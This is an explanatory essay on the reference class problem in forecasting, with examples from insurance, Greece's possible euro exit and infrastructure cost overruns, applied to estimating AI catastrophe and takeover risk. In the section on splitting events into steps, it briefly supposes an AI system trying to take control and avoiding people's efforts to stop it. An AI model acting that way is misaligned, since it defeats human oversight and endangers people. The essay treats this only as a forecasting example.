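# Choosing reference classes for one-off events, and their use in estimating AI risk

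## What a reference class is and why one event has many

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. A car insurer, for example, cannot observe the chance that a particular 20-year-old will have an accident next year, because that driver will live through next year only once. But it can look up other drivers of the same age. Suppose its records cover 10,000 of them, of whom 800 had an accident within a year. The base rate of the class is the share of cases in which the outcome occurred, here 8%. The insurer then uses 8% as the new customer's probability of an accident, a step philosophers call direct inference.

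The same customer may also live in a village, and perhaps only 3% of village drivers had an accident. She belongs to both classes, and both figures are correct. The reference class problem is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no obvious way to choose among them. An insurer can usually tolerate this problem, but it is much harder for anyone estimating the chance of an event unlike any before it, such as a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the estimate may depend mostly on which class they choose.

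The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He observed that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty and people with tuberculosis die at different rates. In the twentieth century, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach named the problem and proposed solving it by using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

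### Alfred at the rodeo

A puzzle about a rodeo shows how much the answers from different reference classes can differ. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised it in 1977 to test whether courts should accept purely statistical evidence. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, quote a later version in which 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid. The attendees included 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred, a Canadian former scout, attended. What is the chance that he did not pay?

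| Class | People | Paid | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attendees | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Scouts | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |

The natural way to choose between 99% and 10% is to use the narrower group. All the scouts are attendees, so a forecaster who moves from attendees to scouts is using more of what she knows about Alfred. She can't choose between 10% and 33% this way, because we aren't told that either group lies inside the other. Roth and Tolbert define the problem as one in which an individual belongs to two classes, neither class lies inside the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each.

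The obvious next step is to count Canadian scouts, but the puzzle does not give that number. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, yet only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer was both. There are therefore between one and three Canadian scouts. Depending on how the groups overlap, 0%, 33% or 50% of them did not pay, and that share is based on three people at most.

Roth and Tolbert describe the same trade-off in life insurance. If an insurer includes only people identical to a customer called Alice, the class is empty. To get enough people to estimate a death rate, the insurer has to include some who differ from Alice in age, weight or medical history, and the estimated rate depends on which differences it allows.

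A large class with an extreme base rate can still be the wrong one. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the black men in the club were attendants, so the base rate in that class supported her assumption that he was one. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* uses this case and a simpler version of the rodeo to argue that a high frequency does not by itself justify taking the conclusion for granted, particularly when a mistake would wrong somebody. Bolinger adds that even high confidence requires a reason to think that the class is the relevant one.

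Bolinger illustrates such a reason with an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, in which a doctor may use the cancer rate among tumours of a certain size and shape if she knows that this grouping captures the causes that make tumours cancerous. The causes that produce the outcomes in a class are its generating process, and they must resemble the causes at work in the new case for the class's rate to apply. The same 10% among scouts would be much better evidence about a former scout who came alone if scouting makes people honest than if the scouts paid because a scoutmaster bought tickets for the troop. Bolinger also notes that some philosophers set a higher standard for predictions about people, who may choose to act differently from the rest of their class.

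Insurers and hospitals can still make predictions despite this problem, and Roth and Tolbert explain why. Two formulas for predicting which patients will return to hospital might both match the observed rate of return in every class anyone has checked, yet give different predictions for a large number of patients. Those patients also form a class, so the hospital can count how many of them came back and use the result to find and correct at least one wrong formula. Two equally well-supported formulas therefore cannot keep giving different predictions for a large share of patients. This method requires many disputed cases with known outcomes. Two forecasters who give probabilities of 1% and 30% for a single event have only one case, and whatever happens will be compatible with both numbers.

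### Whether another definition of probability helps

Frequentists define a probability as a frequency in a class, so on their view a single event has no probability until somebody names the class. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the main rival definitions of probability have the same problem in other forms, and Bolinger summarises his argument.

Under the classical definition, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event's probability is the share of equally possible cases in which it occurs. Someone must first divide the possibilities into cases, and the answer depends on how they do it. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all side lengths are equally possible, the chance that the next cube has a side under half a metre is 1/2. If all face areas are equally possible, the chance is 1/4, and if all volumes are, it is 1/8.

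Logical accounts, such as Rudolf Carnap's, treat probability as the degree to which a body of evidence supports a statement. The evidence that Alfred is a scout and the evidence that he is Canadian support "Alfred did not pay" to different degrees, so choosing the evidence amounts to choosing the class. Propensity accounts define probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. The difficulty for them is how to describe the set-up, which could be a scout arriving at the gate or a Canadian arriving at the gate.

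That leaves subjective accounts, on which a probability is a person's degree of confidence. On the most permissive accounts, a person's degrees of confidence only have to be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Someone who holds this view needs no reference class, but she also gets no help with Alfred, since 99%, 10%, 33% or any other figure can be part of a coherent set of beliefs. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories, because they don't make clear why probability should guide anyone's reasoning or choices. Subjectivists who want more guidance also require confidence to follow known frequencies or chances, but then they have to say which frequency it should follow.

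A permissive subjectivist can reply that coherence constrains all of a person's beliefs together, and that shared evidence tends to bring people with different starting points closer to agreement. But that takes a good deal of evidence, and a one-off event supplies little. Devanesan (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. He argues that the philosopher Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of confidence about individual patients does not really solve the difficulty of judging the single case.

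Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if every probability is a probability given some condition. The three rodeo figures are then all true, because each has a different condition. The chance is 99% given that Alfred attended, 10% given that he was a scout, and 33% given that he is Canadian. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question of which figure to rely on when deciding what to believe about Alfred.

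### Inside and outside views

Psychologists took up reference classes after noticing that people often fail to use any. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case itself, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information is about outcomes in similar cases, such as the sales of other novels. A forecast based on the causes and details of the case is now called an inside view, and one based on the outcomes of similar cases is called an outside view.

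In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he learned the difference between the inside and outside views. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long the draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about comparable teams he had known. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he hadn't connected the two. The book took eight more years, and the education ministry never used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance a fluke. He claims only that, with a well-chosen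 class, the method shows roughly where the answer lies.

Inside views of plans tend to go wrong because a plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of delaying a building, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. A planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss them all. The outside view includes their combined effect without anyone having to list them, because similar mishaps delayed earlier buildings.

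Most forecasters have some information of both kinds, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine them. Start from the class average and move towards the intuitive estimate, but only as far as past accuracy justifies:

estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a rough *r* of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

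Kahneman and Tversky anticipated and accepted the objection that a forecaster who follows this procedure will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet observed, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. They replied that fallible forecasters can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional, which in most situations is not worthwhile. This reply is persuasive for a publisher with a long list of books, but less so when there is one forecast to make and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.

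Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used "inside view" in their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which is about decision makers' tendency to treat each problem as unique. LessWrong's *Inside Outside View* records that people now apply "outside view" to more than forecasts from a reference class. It is still useful to distinguish those forecasts from analogies, which compare an event with one or a few past cases without a counted class or a frequency. An analogy may be informative, but it doesn't provide a base rate.

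### Dissimilarity and rarity

A reference class can be a poor basis for a forecast because its cases are unlike the new one (dissimilarity), or because it has too few cases or none in which the outcome occurred (rarity). For example, an airliner of a new design may have made 5,000 flights without a crash. Those flights closely resemble its next one, but a forecaster cannot tell from them whether the risk of a crash is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. The record of all powered flight includes many crashes, but most were of aircraft that have little in common with the new one.

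Kahneman and Tversky suggested different remedies for dissimilar cases and for missing data. The cost of a novel product is hard to forecast from the costs of earlier products, because they differ so much from it and from one another. They suggested using percentage cost overruns instead, which are easier to compare across technologies because they reflect how realistic planners are, and this is similar across fields. Missing data is a problem for long-range forecasts, such as England's share of the world market in a future kind of urban transport. For this forecast, they proposed starting from England's present shares in other technologies and adjusting for the trend. Both remedies have limits. Kahneman and Tversky counted the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among the problems with little or no relevant distributional information, and warned that sparse data cannot yield reliable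 estimates of extreme outcomes.

A forecaster who narrows a reference class to get closer matches often has too few cases left, and widening it to get more cases often lets in poorer matches. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't make dissimilar cases similar.

Reference classes for AI risk have both defects. An AI catastrophe here means an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity. Existing AI systems are the closest class, and none of them has caused such a catastrophe, but they may be a poor match for the far more capable systems that people worry about. Earlier technologies supply many more cases, also without a catastrophe on that scale, but most of them resemble AI only loosely. Terrible outcomes are common only in classes such as species that humans drove extinct or peoples whom conquerors subdued, and the resemblance of these classes to AI is the most open to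 dispute. No historical record can include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to consult it. Published estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction that start from a reference class range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

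## Stating the event and choosing how narrow a class to use

A forecaster can't count past cases until she has decided what would count as one, and people often mistakenly answer a different question from the one asked. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives an example from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, co-led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. One question was whether Swiss or French medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong views on the subject took this to mean "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best forecasters listed the ways polonium could have entered the body, of which an Israeli assassination was only one, and so gave a higher probability. Investigators did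 find evidence of polonium.

The phrase "AI risk" can lead to the same mistake, because people use it for several events with different precedents. Humans have never gone extinct, so a forecaster who wants examples of extinction has to look at other species. For the death of 10% of humanity, now more than 800 million people, she can also use wars, famines and epidemics, ranked by the share of the world's population they killed. The Second World War killed about 3%, and the Black Death probably killed more than 10%. For an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over most of what people now control, the relevant classes include coups, revolutions and conquests. There have been hundreds of these, and most killed a tiny share of humanity.

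A rate for one of these events can't be used as a rate for another. Any extinction caused by AI is also an AI catastrophe, so extinction can't be more probable than catastrophe. Takeover and catastrophe overlap, but either could happen without the other. AI systems could take control and leave everyone alive, and a terrorist group could use AI to design a pandemic that kills a billion people without any AI system gaining control. Someone who looks up how often coups succeed and reports that figure as a probability of extinction has switched from takeover to extinction.

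Forecasting sites try to settle borderline cases in advance. In September 2015 Good Judgment Open (2015) asked whether Greece's exit from the eurozone would be officially announced before 1 January 2017. A secret decision to leave would not have counted, nor would an announcement a day late. The site closed the question as "no" at the end of 2016. The usual definition of an AI catastrophe is much looser. For instance, it leaves open whether AI "caused" a pandemic that terrorists started with its help if they could have started it without AI. A forecaster who thinks it did should look at past bioterrorism as well as past technologies.

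### Risk per year and risk per invention

A base rate also needs a unit. If the risk of some disaster is 0.1% a year, and stays at that level, the chance that it happens at least once in 50 years is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 4.9%.

Another forecaster might count inventions instead of years, find that about one dangerous invention in twenty led to disaster, and also put the risk from the next one at 4.9%. The two forecasts are equal today but have different implications. Suppose 20 years pass without a disaster. The first forecaster now gives 3.0% for the remaining 30 years. The second still gives 4.9% if the invention has yet to arrive and she expects it within the period, but close to zero if it arrived long ago and did no harm. Delaying the invention by ten years avoids about one percentage point of risk on the yearly view, but on the per-invention view it reduces risk only if people use the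 time to make the invention safer.

Yearly rates suit events that could happen at any time. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) illustrates the method of Tetlock's best forecasters with the chance of another war between North and South Korea. About 50 years had passed since the two last fought, so a forecaster might start from no more than about 20% per decade and adjust for current events. A steady 20% per decade is about 2.2% a year, and the estimated chance of war before a fixed deadline should fall as the deadline approaches. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that his team sometimes lowered its forecasts too quickly and lost points when something happened at the last minute.

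Both units are hard to apply to AI. A yearly rate that starts in the 1950s includes decades in which no AI system could have harmed more than a few people, and those years provide little evidence about more capable systems. A rate per invention requires a definition of one invention, which could be AI as a whole or each major new model. If each model carries a 0.1% risk, the total risk reaches 4.9% after 50 models, whether companies release them over five decades or two years.

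### Splitting an event into steps

An event without precedent may consist of steps that have precedents. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises Tetlock's account of how superforecasters, people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, use such precedents. They break the question into parts, take an outside view of each, and cautiously adjust for details of the case. They then seek other people's opinions, including on whether they have split the question in the right way.

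Dawn's *Forecasts about Greek eurozone exit*, a newspaper article from the height of the crisis, describes a Greek exit from the euro as the end of a sequence of events and of choices by voters and politicians. Suppose a forecaster splits the exit into a default, the closure of the banks and the introduction of a new currency. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Probability on its own | Probability given the earlier steps |
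|---|---|---|
| Greece defaults | 30% | 30% |
| The banks close | 20% | 60% |
| Greece introduces a new currency | 5% | 25% |
| All three | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The right-hand column follows the rules of probability, which require each step's probability to assume that the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A forecaster who multiplies the numbers in the middle column instead assumes that a default doesn't make a bank closure more likely, and her answer is fifteen times too low. In the summer of 2015, two of these steps happened within two days of each other when Greece closed its banks and missed a payment to the International Monetary Fund, though it still kept the euro.

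Ignoring the links between steps can also make an estimate too high. If a smaller accident would lead governments to shut dangerous AI systems down, the later steps towards a catastrophe become less likely once the accident has happened. Breaking the event into more steps doesn't solve the problem. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and a forecaster may forget that the event could also happen by a route that skips some of them. Adding up separate routes helped people on the Arafat question, but it can also produce too high a total. When Kokotajlo answered a series of questions about human extinction from different causes, his probabilities were heading for a total above 100%, and he had to lower them all.

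Each step after the first also needs a reference class limited to cases in which the earlier steps had already happened. For the last step in the Greek example, that class is countries that had already defaulted and closed their banks, which is much smaller than the class of all countries in a currency union. AI takeover might happen if someone built a capable enough system, the system tried to take control, and people failed to stop it. The record of how often people stop misbehaving software is a poor guide to the last step, because most of those programs were not trying to avoid being stopped. The relevant cases are those in which an intelligent opponent had already got past the first safeguards. Splitting an event therefore helps most with the early steps, and close cases are again scarce for the last ones.

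### Greece in wider and narrower classes

Some critics told Tetlock that questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone concerned unique events, to which nobody could assign probabilities. Tetlock usually answers that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Yet Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention a Greek exit while explaining how people can state their beliefs when no reference class exists. Both positions make sense, because whether a Greek exit has precedents depends on how narrowly a forecaster describes it.

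About five eurozone members had been in a debt crisis by 2015, including Ireland and Portugal, and none had left the euro. The wider class of all eurozone members had a combined 223 years of membership between the euro's launch in 1999 and the end of 2014, also without an exit. With either class, the forecaster has to estimate the rate of an outcome with no recorded case. To find exits, she has to widen the class to members of any currency union. Several successor states of the Soviet Union gave up the rouble in the early 1990s, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia adopted separate currencies within weeks of becoming separate countries.

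Each of these classes contains the one before it, so the forecaster can widen the class in steps and see what she gains and loses each time. The widest class supplies the outcomes that the narrower ones lack, but a different process produced most of them: they followed the break-up of a state, whereas Greece would have left the euro because of its debts. She might do better with a class outside this sequence, such as disputes between governments and their foreign creditors. These have causes similar to those of the Greek crisis, but mostly involve countries that have their own currency. Despite these difficulties, economists published quite precise odds of a Greek exit, as Dawn observed.

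### Four rules for choosing a class

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed rules for choosing how narrow a class to use, and one example can show how the rules differ. Suppose a country has 400 chemical plants, and 20 of them (5%) had a serious accident in their first ten years. A company is about to build a new plant. Ten of the 400 use the same process as the new plant, and two of those ten (20%) had such an accident. How likely is the new plant to have a serious accident in its first ten years?

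Reichenbach's rule, to take the narrowest class with reliable statistics, is still in use. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, includes a prompt with an instruction to make the base rate as specific as possible "without losing confidence that the number is correct". Under the rule, the forecaster should use the ten similar plants if ten cases are enough. But a standard 95% confidence interval for two accidents in ten is about 3% to 56%, compared with about 3% to 8% for 20 in 400. She has to decide for herself whether the narrower figure is reliable enough to report 20% rather than 5%.

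The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap, as with the Canadian scouts at the rodeo. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn considers the chance that Flint, a neighbour's dachshund, will live to twelve. Suppose 60% of small-breed dogs live that long and 40% of boarhounds do. Dachshunds are small boarhounds, and there are no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases. Thorn thinks this is too strict, and that someone who knows nothing else can reasonably put Flint's chance between 40% and 60%.

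Devanesan gives a medical example that counts against Thorn's suggestion. A doctor may know how well each of two drugs works alone but have no data on patients who take both. The effects might add up, cancel out or turn harmful, so the rate for the combination could lie well outside the range between the two known rates. Devanesan concludes that without evidence on how the drugs interact, the doctor has no rational probability to adopt. Thorn's range seems a fair starting point for Flint, since nothing suggests that being small and being a boarhound interact strangely. The range is a much less safe starting point for AI, which belongs to the class of new technologies and perhaps also to the class of intelligent competitors. No earlier case belongs to both classes, and people worry about AI because of that combination.

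Taken literally, Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes also leads to a class of one. The narrowest class for Flint is "Flint", which has only him in it. Its rate of survival to twelve is either 0% or 100%, but this can't help predict whether he will survive, because nobody knows which it is until he reaches twelve or dies. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided this problem by giving every class a range instead of a single rate. Under his rule, a narrower class overrides a broader one only if the broader class's range does not fit inside the narrower class's range. The range for "Flint" is 0% to 100%, so every other range fits inside it and "Flint" never overrides a broader class. In Thorn's illustration, 25% of Californians have a degree, and the figure for southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. Since 25% lies inside that range, Kyburg would use 25% for a southern Californian.

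For the chemical plant, Kyburg's rule selects the broad class, because its range of 3% to 8% fits inside the narrow class's range of 3% to 56%. Thorn argues that the rule makes it too easy to keep a broad class. For example, if the figure for southern Californians lay between 24% and 90%, the rule would still give 25%, although almost the whole range is higher. The problem is worse for unprecedented events, because their closest classes have the widest ranges. The rule would then select a very large class with a precise rate, such as all inventions of the past two centuries, even if its members had little in common with advanced AI.

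Kyburg was also the first to notice that people can construct a class to give whatever answer they like. Thorn's example is the class containing Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reached twelve. Most theories exclude such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, meaning properties that support generalising from observed cases to new ones, but they don't explain which properties those are. Thorn instead proposes criteria for when a statistic is relevant.

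Gerrymandered classes in debates about AI are usually less blatant. "Species that a more intelligent species wiped out" has a base rate of 100%, and "technologies that people feared and then got used to" has a base rate of 0%, because each definition includes the outcome. A forecaster who knows how each case turned out can get the same result without mentioning the outcome, by adding conditions until only the disasters are left. She can guard against this by defining the class with features observable beforehand, giving a causal reason for each feature, and including every case that fits.

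The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous, which means that no way of dividing it would change the rate. If plants near rivers have as many accidents as plants elsewhere, the forecaster should count both to get a larger sample. If plants with the new process have more accidents, she should separate them. This ideal is appealing, but nobody can confirm that a real class meets it. As Roth and Tolbert note, homogeneity is a condition on every possible division, and no finite set of data can verify that. A small class will always appear to fail the condition, because the two plants that had accidents will share some feature that the other eight lack, such as a manager's first name, and dividing the ten by that feature gives rates of 100% and 0%.

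In practice, people use classes that are plainly not homogeneous. A University of Kent blog post gives the example of 2011 guidance on high blood pressure from NICE, the British health institute. The guidance recommended one type of drug as the usual first treatment for patients under 55, and another for older patients and for black patients of African or Caribbean origin. Patients within each group differ in many ways that matter to their treatment. But doctors have to prescribe something, and they can recognise these groups and have evidence about them.

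The same post summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng, who argued in 2009 that courts should treat the choice of a class as a problem of model selection. Statisticians often have to decide whether a more detailed model improves predictions or merely fits accidents in the data. One of their tools is Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*.

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better, so adding a quantity helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty for the larger *k*. A model with one accident rate for all 400 chemical plants scores 160.8. A model with one rate for the ten similar plants and another for the remaining 390 scores 159.9, which is slightly better. A forecaster who follows Cheng would therefore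 use 20%, whereas Kyburg would have used 5%.

That result depends heavily on where a single accident happened. If one of the two accidents had happened at one of the other 390 plants, the detailed model would score 162.4, and the forecaster would switch to the single rate of 5%, changing the answer by a factor of four. An advantage of Cheng's approach is that two people with the same data and the same candidate classes will make the same choice. But it only compares ways of dividing a single set of records. The classes that people propose for AI, such as extinct species, conquered peoples and new technologies, come from separate records of different things, so no score can show which of them is the best model of an event that none of them contains.

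### How much weight to give the broad class

The forecaster doesn't have to choose one class and discard the other. She can treat the broad rate as if it were evidence from *m* extra cases and add those to the narrow class:

estimate = (narrow events + *m* × broad rate) / (narrow cases + *m*).

With *m* = 20, the broad rate of 5% contributes one imaginary accident in 20 imaginary plants. Together with the two real accidents in ten real plants, that makes 3 in 30, or 10%. (The ten plants are also among the 400, but removing them changes the estimates below by less than half a percentage point.)

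The forecaster should choose a large *m* if she thinks plants with different processes have much the same risk, because the other plants are then nearly as informative as the ten, and a small *m* if she thinks each process has its own risk. A standard way to make this exact is to suppose that the true rates of different groups follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) centred on 5%. Each value of *m* then implies a typical spread of group rates and a probability of seeing exactly two accidents in ten.

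| *m* | Estimate for the new plant | Typical distance of group rates from 5% | Chance of two accidents in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5% | 12.6 points | 3.7% |
| 20 | 10% | 4.8 points | 7.8% |
| 200 | 5.7% | 1.5 points | 7.6% |

The last column shows that the data from the ten plants provide little evidence about the right weight. What happened is about equally probable with *m* = 20 and *m* = 200, but *m* = 20 gives nearly twice the estimate. It is about half as probable with *m* = 2, which gives three times the estimate of *m* = 200. Two forecasters could agree on every accident in the record and still report 6% and 17%, because they disagree about how similar the plants are.

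More groups would help. If the 400 plants used 40 different processes, the forecaster could set *m* by measuring how much accident rates vary between processes. Business forecasters often have data on many groups. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) forecasts Amazon's sales growth from 1,073 similar firms, selected statistically from 30 years of records. With so much data, an analyst can test stricter and looser definitions of "similar" to see which would have predicted past growth best.

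Planners of large infrastructure projects have fewer cases and less exact advice. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice of a class "both art and science" and describes getting valid data on past projects as the hardest part of the work. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no set of earlier AI-like transitions whose rates she could compare. She has to base *m* on an argument about causes, and she should show how much her estimate moves when she changes *m*.

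### One prediction and many

The chemical plant's forecaster could learn which weight works if she made enough forecasts. Similarly, the hospital that Roth and Tolbert describe can use its patients' outcomes to correct conflicting models of who will return. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of returning and the other gives each a 30% chance. The first model then predicts 100 returns and the second predicts 300. If 200 patients return, both models are off by ten percentage points, and with any other number, at least one is off by more. The hospital corrects the worse model for those patients and looks for the next large group on which the models disagree.

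Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between its forecasts and what happened. The score can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 patient records would bring two reasonably accurate models to within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients. This number does not grow with the amount of information the hospital has about each patient.

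The procedure can't resolve a disagreement about a single case, such as one between two forecasters who give a catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 30%. Ten comparable events without a catastrophe would count heavily against the higher figure, since a 30% risk would produce ten safe outcomes in a row less than 3% of the time. With one event, the first forecaster gives a safe outcome a probability of 99% and the second gives it 70%, so a safe outcome would favour the first by only 1.4 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the second by 30 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to prevent it. Observers can still compare the two forecasters' methods on other events, but they would then have to argue about whether success there carries over to this case.

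Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, and someone has to choose which features of a situation to describe and how to turn that description into a number. His example is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently might have given her another figure. In Höltgen's view, neither figure would be wrong about her "true" risk, because she has no such hidden property to measure.

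Hájek suggests that the conflict disappears once every probability states its condition. Höltgen replies that stating the condition still doesn't fix the number, because two mortality tables can give different figures for people who fit the same description. In his view, a good method is one that gives calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur, so if 100 events are each forecast at 60%, 60 of them should occur. A person who dislikes getting wet three times as much as she dislikes carrying an umbrella on a dry day should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above that threshold and on the days below it, she can predict how well this policy will serve her over the year. Choosing between classes then means choosing between methods, and she should pick one that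 is likely to be calibrated on the events she cares about.

Höltgen's argument does seem to dissolve the problem for rain, but for a one-off catastrophe it changes the question without making it much easier. One forecaster may have a method calibrated on new technologies and another a method calibrated on encounters between species, and they still have to decide which set an AI catastrophe belongs with. The argument also requires the events in a set to matter equally, because otherwise it isn't enough to know how many will occur. Hardly anything matters as much as the death of 10% of humanity, so there is no large set of equally important events over which errors could balance out.

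Höltgen acknowledges much of this. He thinks that for a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, it is too much to assume that the forecasts will be calibrated. A method's good record elsewhere still gives some reason, though possibly a weak one, to trust it on a single case, and he suggests that people may sensibly be more averse to risk here than over many small bets. He also interprets what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people cannot put a probability on an outcome, as having no prediction method that they trust. By that standard, a base rate for AI catastrophe is of little use until someone has shown that the method behind it predicts something.

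## Testing whether a class predicts

To find out whether a class predicts, a forecaster can examine what its members have in common and how they came to be in it. She can also look at experiments on whether people who consult similar cases forecast better than people who don't.

### Six checks on a class

Suppose a city wants to know how likely a planned tram line is to go far over budget. A forecaster collects past projects and works out what share went far over budget. She can make six checks before relying on that share.

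1. The members share a generating process with the new case. She lists the causes that usually produce the outcome in the class and looks for each of them in the new case. Tram lines tend to overrun because builders find unexpected pipes under the streets, the design changes, and promoters understate costs to win funding. A bypass across farmland has few pipes beneath it, so road projects make a weaker class for a tram. If she can't name the causes, she has little reason to expect the rate to carry over.

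2. The rate is stable over time. She sorts the members by date and compares the older half with the newer half. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, note that cost overruns on infrastructure projects have stayed high throughout the 70 years for which comparable data exist, so even old projects are informative. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply, by contrast, so the early jets would exaggerate the risk of flying today. A small class can hide a trend or suggest a false one. If 12 of 50 older members and 6 of 50 newer ones had the outcome, the rate seems to have halved, but a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time with no real change.

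3. Nobody looked at the outcomes when deciding what belongs in the class. She writes down a rule for membership and gives it, with a long list of candidates, to a colleague who doesn't know how they turned out. She looks up the outcomes only after the colleague has marked the ones that qualify. This doesn't work for famous cases, because everybody knows how they ended. For those she can ask several people to apply the rule separately and report how much the rate varies between them.

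4. The class includes the cases where nothing happened. People remember disasters and write about them, so she should start from a list that someone compiled for another purpose, such as a register of building permits. Suppose there were 200 border crises, of which 10 led to war, and historians have described all 10 wars but only 20 of the peaceful endings. A forecaster who works from history books will find a rate of 33% instead of 5%. Incomplete records can hide failures too. An average of completion times for the curriculum teams that Seymour Fox described to Kahneman would leave out all those that never finished.

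5. There are enough members for the variation among them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest at least 20 to 30 projects as a start. That may be enough to estimate a typical overrun, but if 6 of 30 members had some yes-or-no outcome, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 8% to 39%. She can remove each member in turn and see how far the answer moves, remembering that a wider class brings in poorer matches. Relying on one case is riskier still. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describe how US officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing it only with Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

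6. The rate predicts members held out of the calculation. She estimates the rate from the older members, uses it to forecast the newer ones, and compares the result with what a rival class would have given. Suppose 8 of 40 older tram lines doubled their budgets. She gives each of 20 newer lines a 20% chance of doing so, and 5 of them do. Her Brier score is 0.19, where lower is better. Someone who used a rate of 5% from road projects would have scored 0.23, and someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

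### A tram that cost more than its class predicted

A class can do well on most of these checks and still give a poor forecast, as the Edinburgh tram shows. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport issued guidance on cost overruns that drew on 260 transport projects, including 46 rail projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects, co-wrote it. He had turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a method called reference class forecasting, in which a planner first decides how sure she wants to be of staying within budget. To be 80% sure, she increases her cost estimate by the overrun that 80% of past projects did not exceed. For rail this was 57%, and for an even chance it was 40%.

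The method was first used in practice in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup used these figures to review plans for a tram line between Edinburgh's city centre and its airport. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The rail class implied a budget of £357 million for an even chance of covering the cost and £400 million for an 80% chance. A line over much the same route opened in 2014 at a reported cost of £776.7 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices, 57% more than the £400 million estimate.

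Arup had warned that its figures were probably too low. The class contained the right kind of project, but the guidance measured overruns from the budgets that projects had when their funders decided to build. Edinburgh's estimate came from an earlier stage, when its plans were vaguer.

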